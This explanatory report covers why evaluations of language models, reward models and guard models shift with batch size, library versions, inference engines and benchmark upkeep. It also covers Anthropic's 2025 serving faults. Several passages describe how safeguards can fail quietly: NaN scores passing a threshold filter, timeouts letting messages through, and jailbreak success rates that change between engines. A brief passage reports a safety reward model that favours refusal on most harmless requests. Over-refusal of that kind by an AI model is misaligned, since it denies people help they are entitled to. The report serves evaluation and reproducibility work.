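The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) launched *RewardBench*, a benchmark and harness for reward models, in March 2024. It measures agreement, or how often a reward model gives the higher score to the answer marked as better. Its developers later added a command for testing a reward model on any set of preferences.

A user of this command then reported that the agreement of the model beaver-7b-v1.0-cost changed with the batch size. The batch size is the number of texts that the computer processes together, and it should not affect the result. Agreement was 0.429 with a batch size of 1, 0.476 with 2 and 0.480 with 3. The test had 985 questions, so the rise from 0.429 to 0.480 amounts to about 50 of them.

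The Beaver model appears to be a safeguard, so this is one of the few cases that apply directly to safety tools. In sample results from the README of Ai2's *RewardBench*, it rated the refusal higher for 97% of dangerous requests, but rated the helpful answer higher for only 28% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. This bias toward refusal may also explain why it matched general preferences less than half the time.

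Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes how the developers dropped their other work to look for a bug. They found several, mostly outside their own code.

Developers put five identical texts in one batch and scored them with a reward model built on DeBERTa, a language model from Microsoft. The scores were −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57. Under the usual preference formula, the gap between the highest and lowest scores means a 68% chance that a person would prefer one copy to another. A reward model with a different base gave all five copies −1.1133. Rounding is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, since when Kasa and colleagues moved a text to another place in a batch at full precision, its raw score shifted by about 0.00001. Interconnects concluded that Hugging Face's code for DeBERTa didn't properly support batches, yet gave no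 warning or error.

Truncation, which shortens texts that exceed the length limit, caused another problem. In many reward models, the score is read at a special end token. With one model built on Mistral, the tokenizer cut off the end of a long text without adding the end token, even though the developers had turned on the option to add it, so there was no proper place to read the score.

Many published reward models also had several outputs, although a reward model normally needs only one. Some of these models use the extra outputs and come with code to handle them. For the rest, it was unclear which output was the reward. If an update made a wrapper read a different output, users would get a plausible score that meant something different.

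The developers fixed the problem by turning truncation off and putting the padding on the left. They also noticed that the user had run the Beaver model with the wrong chat template.

| Beaver model | Batch sizes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| User's report | 1, 2, 3 | 42.9% to 48.0% |
| Developers, no repairs, wrong template | 1, 5 | 43.1% to 47.7% |
| Developers, repairs, wrong template | 1, 2, 3, 5, 20 | 46.5% to 47.9% |
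| Developers, repairs, correct template | 1, 3, 5, 20 | 45.2% to 46.1% |

The repairs removed most of the variation. The correct template gave lower agreement than the wrong one, so higher agreement does not prove that a setup is correct.

In the runs without repairs, the preferred answers averaged 2.637 at both batch sizes and the rejected ones averaged 2.724 at both, but agreement changed by 4.6 percentage points. Individual scores rose and fell, but the changes cancelled out in the averages. An operator who watches only a reward model's average score could miss a change of this size.

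Interconnects expected an error of 1 to 3% to remain in most results of this type. It also suggested that better reward models would be less sensitive, because they leave a wider gap between the scores of good and bad answers. The published runs don't really support that. A strong model with an average gap of 2.64 varied by 1.1 points across batch sizes, while an older one with a gap of 0.82 varied by 1.0. These are only two models, so the idea could still be right in general.

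RewardBench's developers later began to report the average gap along with the agreement. A new version, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), replaced most of the pairs with sets of four answers, only one of which is correct. It also added questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these questions, a reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be wider than the spread among the correct ones, so the size of the scores matters as well as their order.

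The software now comes with a file of reference settings for individual models. The README's sample command for the Beaver model specifies both the chat template and a batch size of 16, the two settings at issue in the original report. Ai2 also provides two containers, one with PyTorch 2.8 or earlier and the other with PyTorch 2.9, which vLLM requires. These additions make it easier to repeat a test under the same conditions, but scores can still depend on those conditions, and results from the two containers may not match.

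### A reward model that needed an update

An old library can cause a wrong score, as users of a Skywork reward model found in 2024. Skywork had published a sample script with its expected scores, 0.5625 for the first answer and −8.5 for the second. In *unexpected results*, ShikaiChen reported getting −4.5 and −6.03 from the 27-billion-weight model. The model files were intact, and Skywork's smaller model gave the expected scores on the same machine.

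Skywork replied with a list of the library versions it had used. ShikaiChen then upgraded flash-attn, a library that speeds up the attention calculation, from version 2.5.6 to 2.6.3 and got the correct scores.

The wrong scores still put the first answer ahead, so a test that checks only the order would not have caught the fault on this pair. But the gap had shrunk from about 9.1 to 1.5. Under the preference formula, the probability that the first answer is preferred had fallen from 99.99% to 82%. A developer who used those scores to train a language model would have given it a much weaker signal than intended. Malik and colleagues list two versions of this model, Skywork's 27-billion-weight reward model, among the top eight on their benchmark in 2025.

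ShikaiChen also tried the model in float16, a 16-bit number format that Skywork had not tested. Both scores came back as NaN ("not a number"). In most programming languages, testing whether NaN is greater than or less than 0.5 gives false either way. A filter that blocks messages scoring above 0.5 would therefore let a message with a NaN score through, while one that accepts only messages scoring below 0.5 would block it.

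### The Llama Guard 2 example

When Meta released Llama Guard 2 in April 2024, the official sample code classified a harmless text as S1, the category for violent crimes. MarktHart asked in *Given example code results in S1* whether the code or the model was broken. The maintainers reproduced the error and traced it to how the Hugging Face example built the prompt. A separate example in Meta's own collection worked. Hugging Face corrected its version on 19 April.

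MarktHart had noticed that the faulty example gave the right answer, "safe", in float16, so someone testing it in that format would have seen nothing wrong. The badly built prompt had apparently made the verdict so close that a change of number format could change it.

The sample was wrong from the start, so this was not decay, but templates do change after release. In the same month, pcuenq, in *template-format*, updated Llama Guard 2's chat template by replacing a single line. That line may have contained a lot of text, because the usual settings file stores the whole template on one line.

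Transformers also used to supply a default chat template for any model that came without one, and the default might not match the format the model had learned. According to a reply in the forum thread *Chat_template is not set & throwing error*, this led to various issues, and users now have to add a template themselves. Older code that relied on the default now stops with an error instead of running with a template that may be wrong.

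### Current guard models and Transformers 5

As of December 2026, no published case seems to link a changed verdict in a current guard model to version 5 of Transformers. That is weak evidence that the update was harmless, because most public reports of changed scores come from individual users who noticed something odd, and a team that never compares scores before and after an update has nothing to report. It is therefore unknown how often updates change the scores of deployed safeguards. The percentages from Kasa and colleagues can't be used to estimate this, because they come from designed comparisons of general classifiers, not from real traffic.

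Hugging Face's *Transformers v5 release notes*, from January 2026, describe the library's first major release in five years, with 1,200 sets of code changes since the previous minor release. These include a new way of loading weights and redesigned tokenizers, so there were many ways for scores to change.

Programs that load a model without specifying a number format used to get 32-bit numbers. In version 5, Hugging Face changed the default to "auto", which uses the format stored with the model. For recent models, that is often a 16-bit format called bf16. When Kasa and colleagues switched their classifiers from 32-bit numbers to bf16, 3.1% of the threshold decisions changed. The share might be higher or lower for a guard model. Its operator can avoid the change in default by specifying the format.

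Version 5.2.0 introduced a new attention mask system for all models and changed the default attention method for ModernBERT, a language model that developers use as a base for classifiers. The same two kinds of change had surprised the GPT-2 team. This time Hugging Face listed both as breaking changes, so an operator who reads the release notes has some warning.

Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* explains that two libraries prepare text for a model. The tokenizers library splits the text and converts it to numbers, and the Transformers library adds the conventions of a particular model. If a team pins only the tokenizers library, an update to Transformers could still change those conventions.

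Early in 2026, Hugging Face's *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline* changed Transformers' standard text-generation tool to put padding on the left for models of the GPT and Llama type. The usual default had been right padding, which is incorrect for generating text in batches because the model has to continue from padding instead of from the end of the prompt. Llama Guard generates its verdict as text, so if an operator had been running it in batches through this tool with the default setting, some verdicts could change after the update, presumably for the better. Left padding does not guarantee that batching leaves answers unchanged. In *Bug Report*, a user of a recent general-purpose model describes getting different answers from left-padded batches than from single prompts.

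Public reports offer little evidence about guard models specifically. In *Cannot produce correct output for images Llama Guard 3 11B vision*, a user could not get correct verdicts on images and posted a handwritten template for Hugging Face's model server. A faulty template is one possible cause, but the report doesn't confirm it.

Llama Guard 4 users had to move to the 4.52 series to leave the preview build, the same series in which the GPT-2 team's scores had changed. The values at padding positions should not have affected these users, because Llama Guard takes its verdict from the end of the prompt.

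Hugging Face's developers described the preview release *transformers v4.51.3-LlamaGuard-preview* as "stable and improving" and promised to add any necessary fixes to that same release. Two operators who installed it under the same name a few weeks apart could therefore have got different code.

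## Can the program that runs a model change its evaluation result?

The program that runs a model can change its evaluation result even when the weights and test questions stay the same. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) gave one model the same set of school maths problems in several inference engines. The model got 78.5% right in one engine and 61.9% in another.

Most of that gap came from the engines' default settings. Engines also differ in where they round numbers during the calculation, which usually has a smaller effect but is much harder to remove.

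### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round the result of each step. In the 16-bit format float16, whole numbers just above 2,048 are two apart, so a computer cannot store 2,049 and rounds it to 2,048. The result of a sum then depends on how the computer groups it:

(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048

2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050

The other common 16-bit format, bf16, keeps fewer digits, and the same thing happens there at 256.

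A model's raw output for each possible next token comes from sums with thousands of terms. To save time, a GPU splits each sum into groups, adds up the groups in parallel and combines the totals. Engines group the terms differently, so rounding makes their totals differ slightly. Some also keep the intermediate totals in a 32-bit format, which reduces rounding error. All of these totals are reasonable approximations of the exact sum, so the differences between them are not bugs.

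The differences are usually too small to matter. With random sampling off, an engine always picks the token with the highest raw output, which tends to be well above the next highest. But float16 numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart, so two close candidates can tie or swap places. Engines also break ties differently. PyTorch picks the tied token that comes first in the vocabulary, while Pape and colleagues found that the LMDeploy engine picks an arbitrary one.

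Each token depends on the ones before it, so one different token can change the rest of the answer. A model that writes out long reasoning has more chances to reach a point where two tokens are almost equally likely. *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that for one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy varied by up to 9% and response length by up to 9,000 tokens when only the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version changed.

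Llama Guard should be less sensitive to the program that runs it, because its verdict is the first word it writes, so a small difference can't build up over a long output. Only messages that score close to the threshold could get a different verdict. A judge model that reasons at length before giving a grade is as sensitive as the model it is grading.

### Five engines and a reference

Pape and colleagues compared five engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama) with a reference, Hugging Face's Transformers library. They ran five open models with 4 to 30 billion weights on four benchmarks: GSM8K (school maths), GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), SimpleQA Verified (facts) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

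The researchers tried to remove every cause of different answers other than the engine. All the models used float16 weights, because compressing the weights itself changes a model's answers. The researchers applied each model's chat template themselves and gave the engine the finished text. They turned sampling off, sent one question at a time, used a single type of GPU and fixed the version of every engine. Each score is an average over twelve random seeds.

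The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest score that each model got across the six programs, in percentage points.

| Model | GPQA | GSM8K | SimpleQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 5.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 8.6 | 16.6 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

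The gaps between engines hardly affected the ranking of the models, because the models' scores mostly differed by more. In 19 of the 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, the order was the same as with Transformers. The exception was GPQA in LMDeploy, where the DeepSeek model scored half a point above Qwen3 4B, after scoring 2.5 points below it in Transformers.

More answers changed than the scores suggest, because changes from wrong to right offset changes from right to wrong. On GSM8K, the DeepSeek model gave a different final answer in Ollama than in Transformers on 27% of the questions, or more than 360 of 1,319. The researchers found similar gaps when they repeated the maths test on another type of GPU and with sampling turned on.

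### Default settings caused the largest gaps

Many models expect a special marker at the start of the text, which the template normally supplies. Ollama added its own marker even when Pape and colleagues used the option to send a prompt unaltered. Removing it raised Llama's score on GSM8K by 8.3 points and the DeepSeek model's by 7.4. LMDeploy also added a marker for the DeepSeek model, which lowered that model's score by 4.7 points.

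Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to appear again. This suits arithmetic poorly because the working has to repeat the same numbers. Removing the penalty raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.7 points.

With LMDeploy's extra marker removed, the DeepSeek model scored between 78.24% and 78.47% in all the programs except Ollama, a range of about three questions out of 1,319. Rounding therefore explains little of the 16.6-point gap, which comes mainly from Ollama's defaults. Pape and colleagues corrected those defaults one at a time, and neither correction closed the gap by itself.

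The effect of rounding is clearer on GPQA. Qwen3 4B doesn't use a start marker, and turning off the penalty left its score unchanged, but its scores still ranged from 34.8% to 38.9%. GPQA has only 198 questions, so the gap is about eight questions. Turning off prefix caching, which saves time by reusing calculations for text the engine has already processed, raised the DeepSeek model's score by 3.5 points in Ollama and lowered it by 0.5 in llama.cpp. None of the speed features tested consistently raised or lowered scores, so an evaluator can't correct for rounding by adding a fixed amount to the scores from one engine.

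Readers of a published result often can't find out which engine produced it. Pape and colleagues found 9,018 papers from major conferences between 2023 and 2025 whose authors had run open models themselves. Of the 2,257 that offered no code, only 36% named the engine. Engines can also stop being maintained. Of the 200 the researchers counted in January 2026, 44 had received no changes to their main code in six months.

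### Small models, and a possible confusion of causes

Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*, using three small models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights. They compared a baseline of plain Transformers with Transformers' own text-generation tool (the pipeline), LangChain (a popular wrapper, here placed around the pipeline), vLLM and Ollama.

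Six benchmarks of factual knowledge and social bias produced 14 scores, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average difference from the baseline with random sampling off.

| Model | Pipeline | LangChain | vLLM | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000 | 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.055 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.011 |

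vLLM practically matched the baseline for Llama and Gemma but not for Qwen. Qwen's average difference of 0.025 corresponds to 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, and 10 of the 11 scores that the researchers tested for significance had changed. Masoudian and colleagues attribute this to vLLM's own attention code, which orders the arithmetic differently.

Another possible cause is the repetition penalty, which appears in their list of default settings. In Transformers, the default is 1.1 for Qwen and 1.0, meaning no penalty, for Llama and Gemma. In vLLM, it is 1.0 for all three. The researchers don't mention the penalty among the settings they fixed for the runs without sampling. If they left it at its default, Qwen, the only model whose results differed, was also the only one that ran with a penalty in the baseline and without one in vLLM.

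Another of their tests fits this explanation. When they set the penalty to 1.1 everywhere and turned sampling on, Qwen's average difference from the baseline on the factual benchmarks, across all the alternatives, fell from 0.017 to 0.007. Other settings changed at the same time, so the test doesn't confirm the explanation. Still, the Qwen result is only weak evidence that rounding alone can move a score by 2.5 points.

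The researchers could not separate the causes of Ollama's differences, because Ollama used a converted copy of the weights and its own template and tokenizer, any of which could have changed the answers. LangChain used the same weights and engine as the baseline, so they attributed its differences to how it prepares the prompt.

Masoudian and colleagues estimate that the engine accounts for 39% of the variation people see with default settings, and that sampling and the defaults account for the rest. The 39% includes LangChain's prompt handling and possibly Qwen's penalty, so the share due to arithmetic must be smaller.

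In the same list, vLLM stops after 16 new tokens and Transformers after 20 unless the user sets a limit, while Ollama has no default limit. In a safety test, an evaluator who forgot to set one could grade only the first dozen words of each answer, before the model had written anything harmful.

### A later version of SGLang

Both studies compared different engines at fixed versions. An operator who keeps the same engine needs to know what happens when that engine is updated, and there is much less evidence about that.

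*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a case involving speculative decoding, which makes a model generate text faster. A small add-on guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses at once and keeps the ones it accepts. The acceptance rate is the share of guesses it keeps.

Verma measured an acceptance rate of about 0.283 for guesses made by an add-on called EAGLE-3. When the same model and add-on later ran on SGLang 0.5.12.post1, the rate was about 0.0005, or one guess in 2,000, and SGLang reported no error.

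Verma could not fully recover the original launch settings, so a changed setting might explain some or all of the drop. Verma therefore presents the case as a warning about reproducibility, not as a controlled test of the new version. Without a record of the engine version and launch command, nobody can now determine whether the new version, a changed setting or both caused the drop.

A fall in the acceptance rate slows generation but should not change the answers, because the main model still checks every token. An accuracy test would therefore not detect it. The slowdown could still weaken a safeguard, since some applications let a message through when the filter takes too long. The risk is greatest for a safety model that writes out its reasoning, because one that outputs a single word gains little speed from guessing ahead in the first place.

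A feature that in theory leaves a model's answers unchanged may still change them in practice. Verma also classes prefix caching as such a feature, but Pape and colleagues saw scores change when they turned it off, because the engine then processed the prompt in different groups. Speculative decoding also changes how many tokens the model processes at once, so it may slightly change the rounding.

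Some other options for speeding up a model do change its output. Verma stored a 14-billion-weight Qwen model's attention cache, its working memory of the text so far, as 8-bit numbers. About 40% of the tokens differed from the ordinary version's, and the model ran 3% slower.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Customers of a hosted model can't see the engine that runs it. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems lowered the quality of answers from its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the company serves Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and each type needs its own optimizations.

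On 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread the load greatly increased the share. It peaked at 16% on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than average.

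On 25 August, a wrong setting on the Google chips began giving high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining fault came from mixing number formats. The models computed token probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format, but Google's compiler, which translates the code for the chip, converted some steps to 32-bit numbers. Different steps could then produce different results for which token was most probable, and the system sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. Engineers removed the workaround on 26 August while rewriting the code, because they believed they had fixed the cause.

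The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. This method could return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which was slightly slower.

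According to Anthropic's public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), the routing fault lasted from 5 August to 4 September. The page lists two models as affected by the token-selection fault from 26 August to 5 September, and a later update adds a third, Claude Opus 3. For about a month, customers therefore intermittently got worse answers from models whose names had not changed.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, such as a bad token in the middle of an answer. The evaluations also did not run continuously on the servers that customers were using, which made a routing fault hard to catch. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that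 day's load-balancing change. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the live service.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces similar complaints in spring 2026 to three causes outside the engine: a lower default for how much the model reasons, a bug that deleted its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short. The instruction had not lowered any score in several weeks of testing, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

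### Safety scores

Only Pape and colleagues measured how well a model resists harmful requests. They ran two of their models on JailbreakBench, a benchmark of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The share of attacks that succeeded against the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 percentage points across engines. Llama 3.1 8B resisted nearly all the attacks in every engine.

The cause of the 8.9-point difference is unknown because the researchers traced causes only on the maths and science benchmarks. The DeepSeek model also lost the most from Ollama's defaults on the maths test, so default settings may explain part of the difference here too.

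The contrast between the two models makes sense if the engine mostly affects prompts on which an attack could either succeed or fail. In vLLM, the attacks succeeded 52% of the time against the DeepSeek model and 2% of the time against Llama. A model against which attacks succeed about half the time probably has many such prompts. A developer who tests a model like this in Transformers and then deploys it in vLLM can't assume that the measured attack success rate still applies.

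Masoudian and colleagues tested social bias but not refusals. Anthropic has not published figures on whether its faults made Claude's answers less safe. Its safety evaluations didn't detect the faults, but that doesn't show that safety was unaffected.

None of these sources tested a safety classifier or a reward model. The 8.9 points were measured on a model's own refusals over whole answers, so they are a poor estimate for a classifier that outputs one word or one score. The change in number format described earlier, which altered 3.1% of threshold decisions in ordinary text classifiers, is a closer comparison. An operator who moves a guard model from one engine to another would still have to measure the error rate on that model with its own threshold.

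## Why do evaluation tools stop working, and do repairs change what they measure?

An evaluation tool can stop working when a library drops a function, a dataset changes format or a website used in a test is redesigned. Repairing the tool can change the scores. Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, tests AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools. After 28 of its 89 tasks were repaired, at least one agent's score rose by more than 10 percentage points (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarks as Software*). Safety benchmarks need repairs too, but no published study seems to have measured how those repairs affect the scores.

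### What users of 57 harnesses reported

Zhao and colleagues collected 19,638 GitHub issues (bug reports, feature requests and questions) about the 57 harnesses in their study, up to January 2026. Two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 377 by hand. They then adjusted the instructions for a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, until its labels mostly matched theirs, and had it label the rest. After they removed issues unrelated to running an evaluation, 16,560 were left, each labelled with a stage of the work and a root cause.

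The largest group of problems, 41.4%, arose at the stage where a harness connects to the model under test, the test data and any judge model. Almost half of the problems with preparing a model involved remote services, with failed logins, changed addresses and request limits. Loading existing datasets accounted for 76% of the problems with preparing test data. For instance, the dataset pile_freelaw became unavailable to users of EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness after a configuration change on Hugging Face, although the harness itself had not changed.

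Installation problems had a different mix of causes. Broken dependencies accounted for 20.1% of them, and incompatible environments, such as the wrong Python version or hardware, accounted for 16.1%.

Across all stages, the same two causes account for only about 13% of issues, or roughly 2,100. Missing features (24.3%), poor documentation (20.3%) and missing checks on data or settings (17.2%) were each more common. Those categories probably include some decay. For example, if a library update makes the installation instructions wrong, the resulting complaint may count as a documentation problem.

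These percentages describe complaints and don't measure how often harnesses fail. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of times people ran each harness, which GitHub doesn't record. Popular projects attract more reports, and someone who never gets a harness installed can't report a fault in its scoring. A crash that stopped a hundred people also counts the same as a request to improve a chart, if each led to one issue.

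Silent faults are the most likely to go unreported. One known case affected BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. The lm-evaluation-harness code looked for answers meaning "unknown" at fixed positions in a list. On a dataset with a different layout, it misclassified more than 8,000 answers without raising an error.

Only 5 of the 57 harnesses (8.8%) can compare new results with old ones and send an alert when scores fall. Thirteen report how uncertain a score is, and twelve offer a ready-made container. The sample includes some safety tools, such as TrustLLM and RewardBench, but Zhao and colleagues don't report results for them separately, so these figures apply to safety evaluation only by analogy.

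### Half of the safety benchmarks with code ran unmodified

Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested safety benchmarks in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*. They looked for every benchmark paper from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to November 2024 on jailbreaks (as in JailbreakBench), prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions) or hallucination, and found 31.

Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, independently tried to run the example scripts on a server with four GPUs. They followed each benchmark's instructions and gave up if four hours of setup and debugging weren't enough. When their results differed, the study counted the better one.

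| Result | Papers | Share of all 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran without changes | 12 | 39% |
| Ran after changes | 9 | 29% |
| Had scripts that did not run | 3 | 10% |
| Had no code to run | 7 | 23% |

In total, the testers could run code from 68% of the papers. Code from 39% ran as published, but that share is of all the papers, including those that never offered any code. Among the 24 papers with scripts, half had code that ran as published, which is the more useful figure for someone who has just downloaded a safety benchmark and wants to know whether it will run.

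Only five of the 31 papers (16%) had a flawless installation guide, and fourteen had guides with problems. Another four had guides that worked but didn't list version numbers, so those guides may well stop working as libraries change.

The most common obstacles were mismatched library versions and file paths that didn't exist on the testers' server. The paths were probably wrong from the start. Nobody had run the same tests when each benchmark came out, so the study can't show how many had worked and then broken. Newer benchmarks were not significantly more likely to run than older ones, but with about 30 benchmarks from two years, only a very strong trend would have shown up.

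The test was also fairly lenient. An example script that finished without an error counted as a success, whether or not the benchmark could still reproduce its published scores.

### Two repairs for the same OpenAI update

Many safety benchmarks use OpenAI's Python library to send prompts to a model or a judge. Version 1.0.0 replaced the old command, `openai.ChatCompletion.create`, with `client.chat.completions.create`. Code that uses the old command crashes with the new version.

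Of the 27 benchmarks with public repositories, 21 used the library, and six of those had version problems. Four used the old command without specifying a library version, so a fresh installation could fetch a version incompatible with their code. The other two mixed old and new commands, and no single version could run all of their code.

Chu and colleagues' two testers ran into these failures separately and fixed them differently. One followed OpenAI's migration guide and rewrote the commands. The other either added code that translated old commands into new ones or altered the library's internals while the program was running. Both approaches got the benchmarks to run. But if two research teams used these different fixes and each wrote only that it had "evaluated on benchmark X", readers could not tell that the teams had run different code.

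The study did not test whether the two repairs gave different scores. Chu and colleagues cite user reports that different versions of the library can produce different responses to the same prompt, even with the same random seed. These reports are weak evidence, because hosted models' responses can vary between requests for other reasons.

Two repaired versions of a tool might also handle errors differently. For example, one might retry a request that times out, while the other records an empty answer. If a program that grades jailbreaks counted the empty answer as a refusal, the model would look safer with the second version. This example is hypothetical, but an ordinary bug could cause it.

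### How Datasets 4.0 stopped GAIA from loading

Many benchmarks broke in July 2025, when Hugging Face's Datasets library stopped supporting loading scripts for security reasons. A loading script was a small Python program, included with a dataset, that fetched and arranged its files. These scripts were useful for datasets with unusual files, but the library ran them on the user's own computer, so loading a dataset could run a stranger's code.

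Hugging Face had already restricted the scripts. It turned off the online preview for datasets that used them because some people were abusing it, according to the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*. A reply in *Dataset Viewer issue* also gives security as the reason. An error message in another thread, *HF auto train dataset load_metric error*, shows that the library would not run a script until the user set an option called `trust_remote_code`. The message included advice to read the script first.

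According to EleutherAI's *Releases*, version 0.4.2 of lm-evaluation-harness set the option to trust dataset scripts to "True" for Hugging Face datasets. This avoided the error and kept tests running, but users no longer had to decide whether to trust each script. In OpenCompass' *Issues*, a user of that harness posted a June 2024 warning from Hugging Face's datasets library that the option would become mandatory in the next major release. The warning included no notice that scripts would stop working altogether.

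Version 4.0.0 of Datasets removed both the scripts and the option. One benchmark affected was GAIA, which has more than 450 questions for AI assistants, some with a PDF, spreadsheet or other file attached. NelsonGc reported in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError* that GAIA would no longer load because it relied on a script called `GAIA.py`. The maintainer replied, "I don't have the bandwidth at the moment", and invited users to contribute a fix.

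jdubkim, in *convert-to-parquet*, offered one that stored the questions in Parquet, a format that holds data but no program. A maintainer of Inspect Evals, a collection of tests for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect harness, asked for it to go in because their version of GAIA depended on the dataset.

The GAIA maintainer checked the proposed repair and found that it didn't download the attached files and that the stored paths didn't lead to any files. The repair had also changed the page that sets the access conditions, which are meant to stop bots from copying the answers. A harness using that version could have given a model a question about a spreadsheet without the spreadsheet, then marked its answer wrong. If the access conditions had disappeared, the answers might have ended up in the training data of later models.

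Before the final repair arrived in October 2025, the maintainer had told people to use a version of the library older than 4.0. According to Hugging Face's *GAIA dataset*, users now download the whole repository, then load the questions from it. The columns for questions and answers kept their names.

*EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2025) describes an August 2025 release that also "temporarily" required a version of Datasets below 4.0.0. A reply in the forum thread *Dataset scripts are no longer supported* recommends downgrading and notes that a companion library may also need an older version. In *Cannot load Conll2003*, someone suggests loading a different copy of the dataset, which is quick but keeps the test the same only if the copy matches the original.

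GAIA measures general ability and isn't a safety benchmark. Any safety dataset that used a loading script would have hit the same error, though.

Updating a harness to fix a loading problem can also change the test. The August release also removed a repeated "Let's think step by step" from the prompts of one reasoning benchmark and let models write longer answers on a maths test. In an older release, EleutherAI corrected the code that reads answers to MGSM, another maths test, and the English score rose from 0 to 50%. The new score is surely more accurate, but it can't be compared with the old one.

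A May release of the harness (EleutherAI, 2026) requires version 0.18 or later of the vLLM inference engine. Someone who updates the harness to get a repaired benchmark may therefore have to update the engine too, and either the repair or the engine update could then explain a new score.

### Why authors leave broken benchmarks alone

The GAIA maintainer's lack of time is not unusual. Chu and colleagues argue that the academic reward system discourages upkeep. Peer review and citation counts don't measure the quality of a paper's code, so researchers gain more from publishing a new benchmark than from maintaining an old one. Much of the extra work falls to early-career researchers, who spend hours debugging other people's code and have little influence over what gets rewarded. Grants are also short, and libraries such as vLLM keep changing after the funding ends.

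Chu and colleagues compared each paper's citations per day with the state of its code to see what the research community rewards. Papers with runnable code were cited more often than papers with no accessible code (p = 0.004). So were papers whose code ran without changes (p = 0.005), but papers whose code needed changes had no significant advantage.

Citations correlated with the standing of the best-known author (0.71, where 1 is a perfect correlation). They did not correlate significantly with how often the authors had updated the code or with its quality as measured by Pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors and poor style.

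These results only partly support the argument. If working code is associated with more citations, authors have some reason to make their code run, at least when the paper comes out, but they seem to get no such reward for maintaining it afterwards. Even that is uncertain, because a modest benefit from maintenance could easily go undetected in a sample of about 30. Citations could also lead to working code, since a widely cited benchmark will have more users who report faults and help to fix them.

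Users may not push hard for better code. In a survey of 42 safety researchers, 36 said that code that runs after some debugging was good enough. Most said they usually spend less than two hours finding out whether a repository is usable. The study's testers needed about two hours on average for the benchmarks that ran, so some researchers probably give up on benchmarks they could have got working.

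### Tests that depend on live websites

Many agent benchmarks send the agent to real websites, which change even if the benchmark's maintainers do nothing. *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday online work, measured the effect by grading the same saved answers more than once. Its judge checks each claim an agent makes against the current version of the web page the agent cited. The agents' average score on 77 tasks was 69.0% when graded right after they finished, 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30.

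The benchmark works this way on purpose, because out-of-date prices are useless. But if the judge graded one of two equally good agents a month late, their scores could differ by more than seven points.

An older benchmark, WebVoyager, has 643 tasks on 15 websites, including Amazon and Google Flights. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergence WebVoyager* that more than 75 of the tasks contain fixed dates. One task is to find a hotel in Bali for 1 to 4 January 2024, which is no longer possible.

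People who use the benchmark usually replace such dates with later ones, but their methods differ. One team added eight months to every date, and many others don't say what they did. The choice matters because some booking sites make an agent click through a calendar month by month, so a date further ahead takes more steps. Akkil and colleagues wrote a version that sets the dates automatically, for instance to 20 days after the test.

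Evaluators also disagree about which WebVoyager tasks to keep. *RMSWeb* (2026), a paper on training web agents, moved the tasks' dates forward and dropped 55 tasks that were out of date for other reasons, leaving 588. Akkil and colleagues' version has 535. Two success rates on WebVoyager can therefore come from different sets of tasks.

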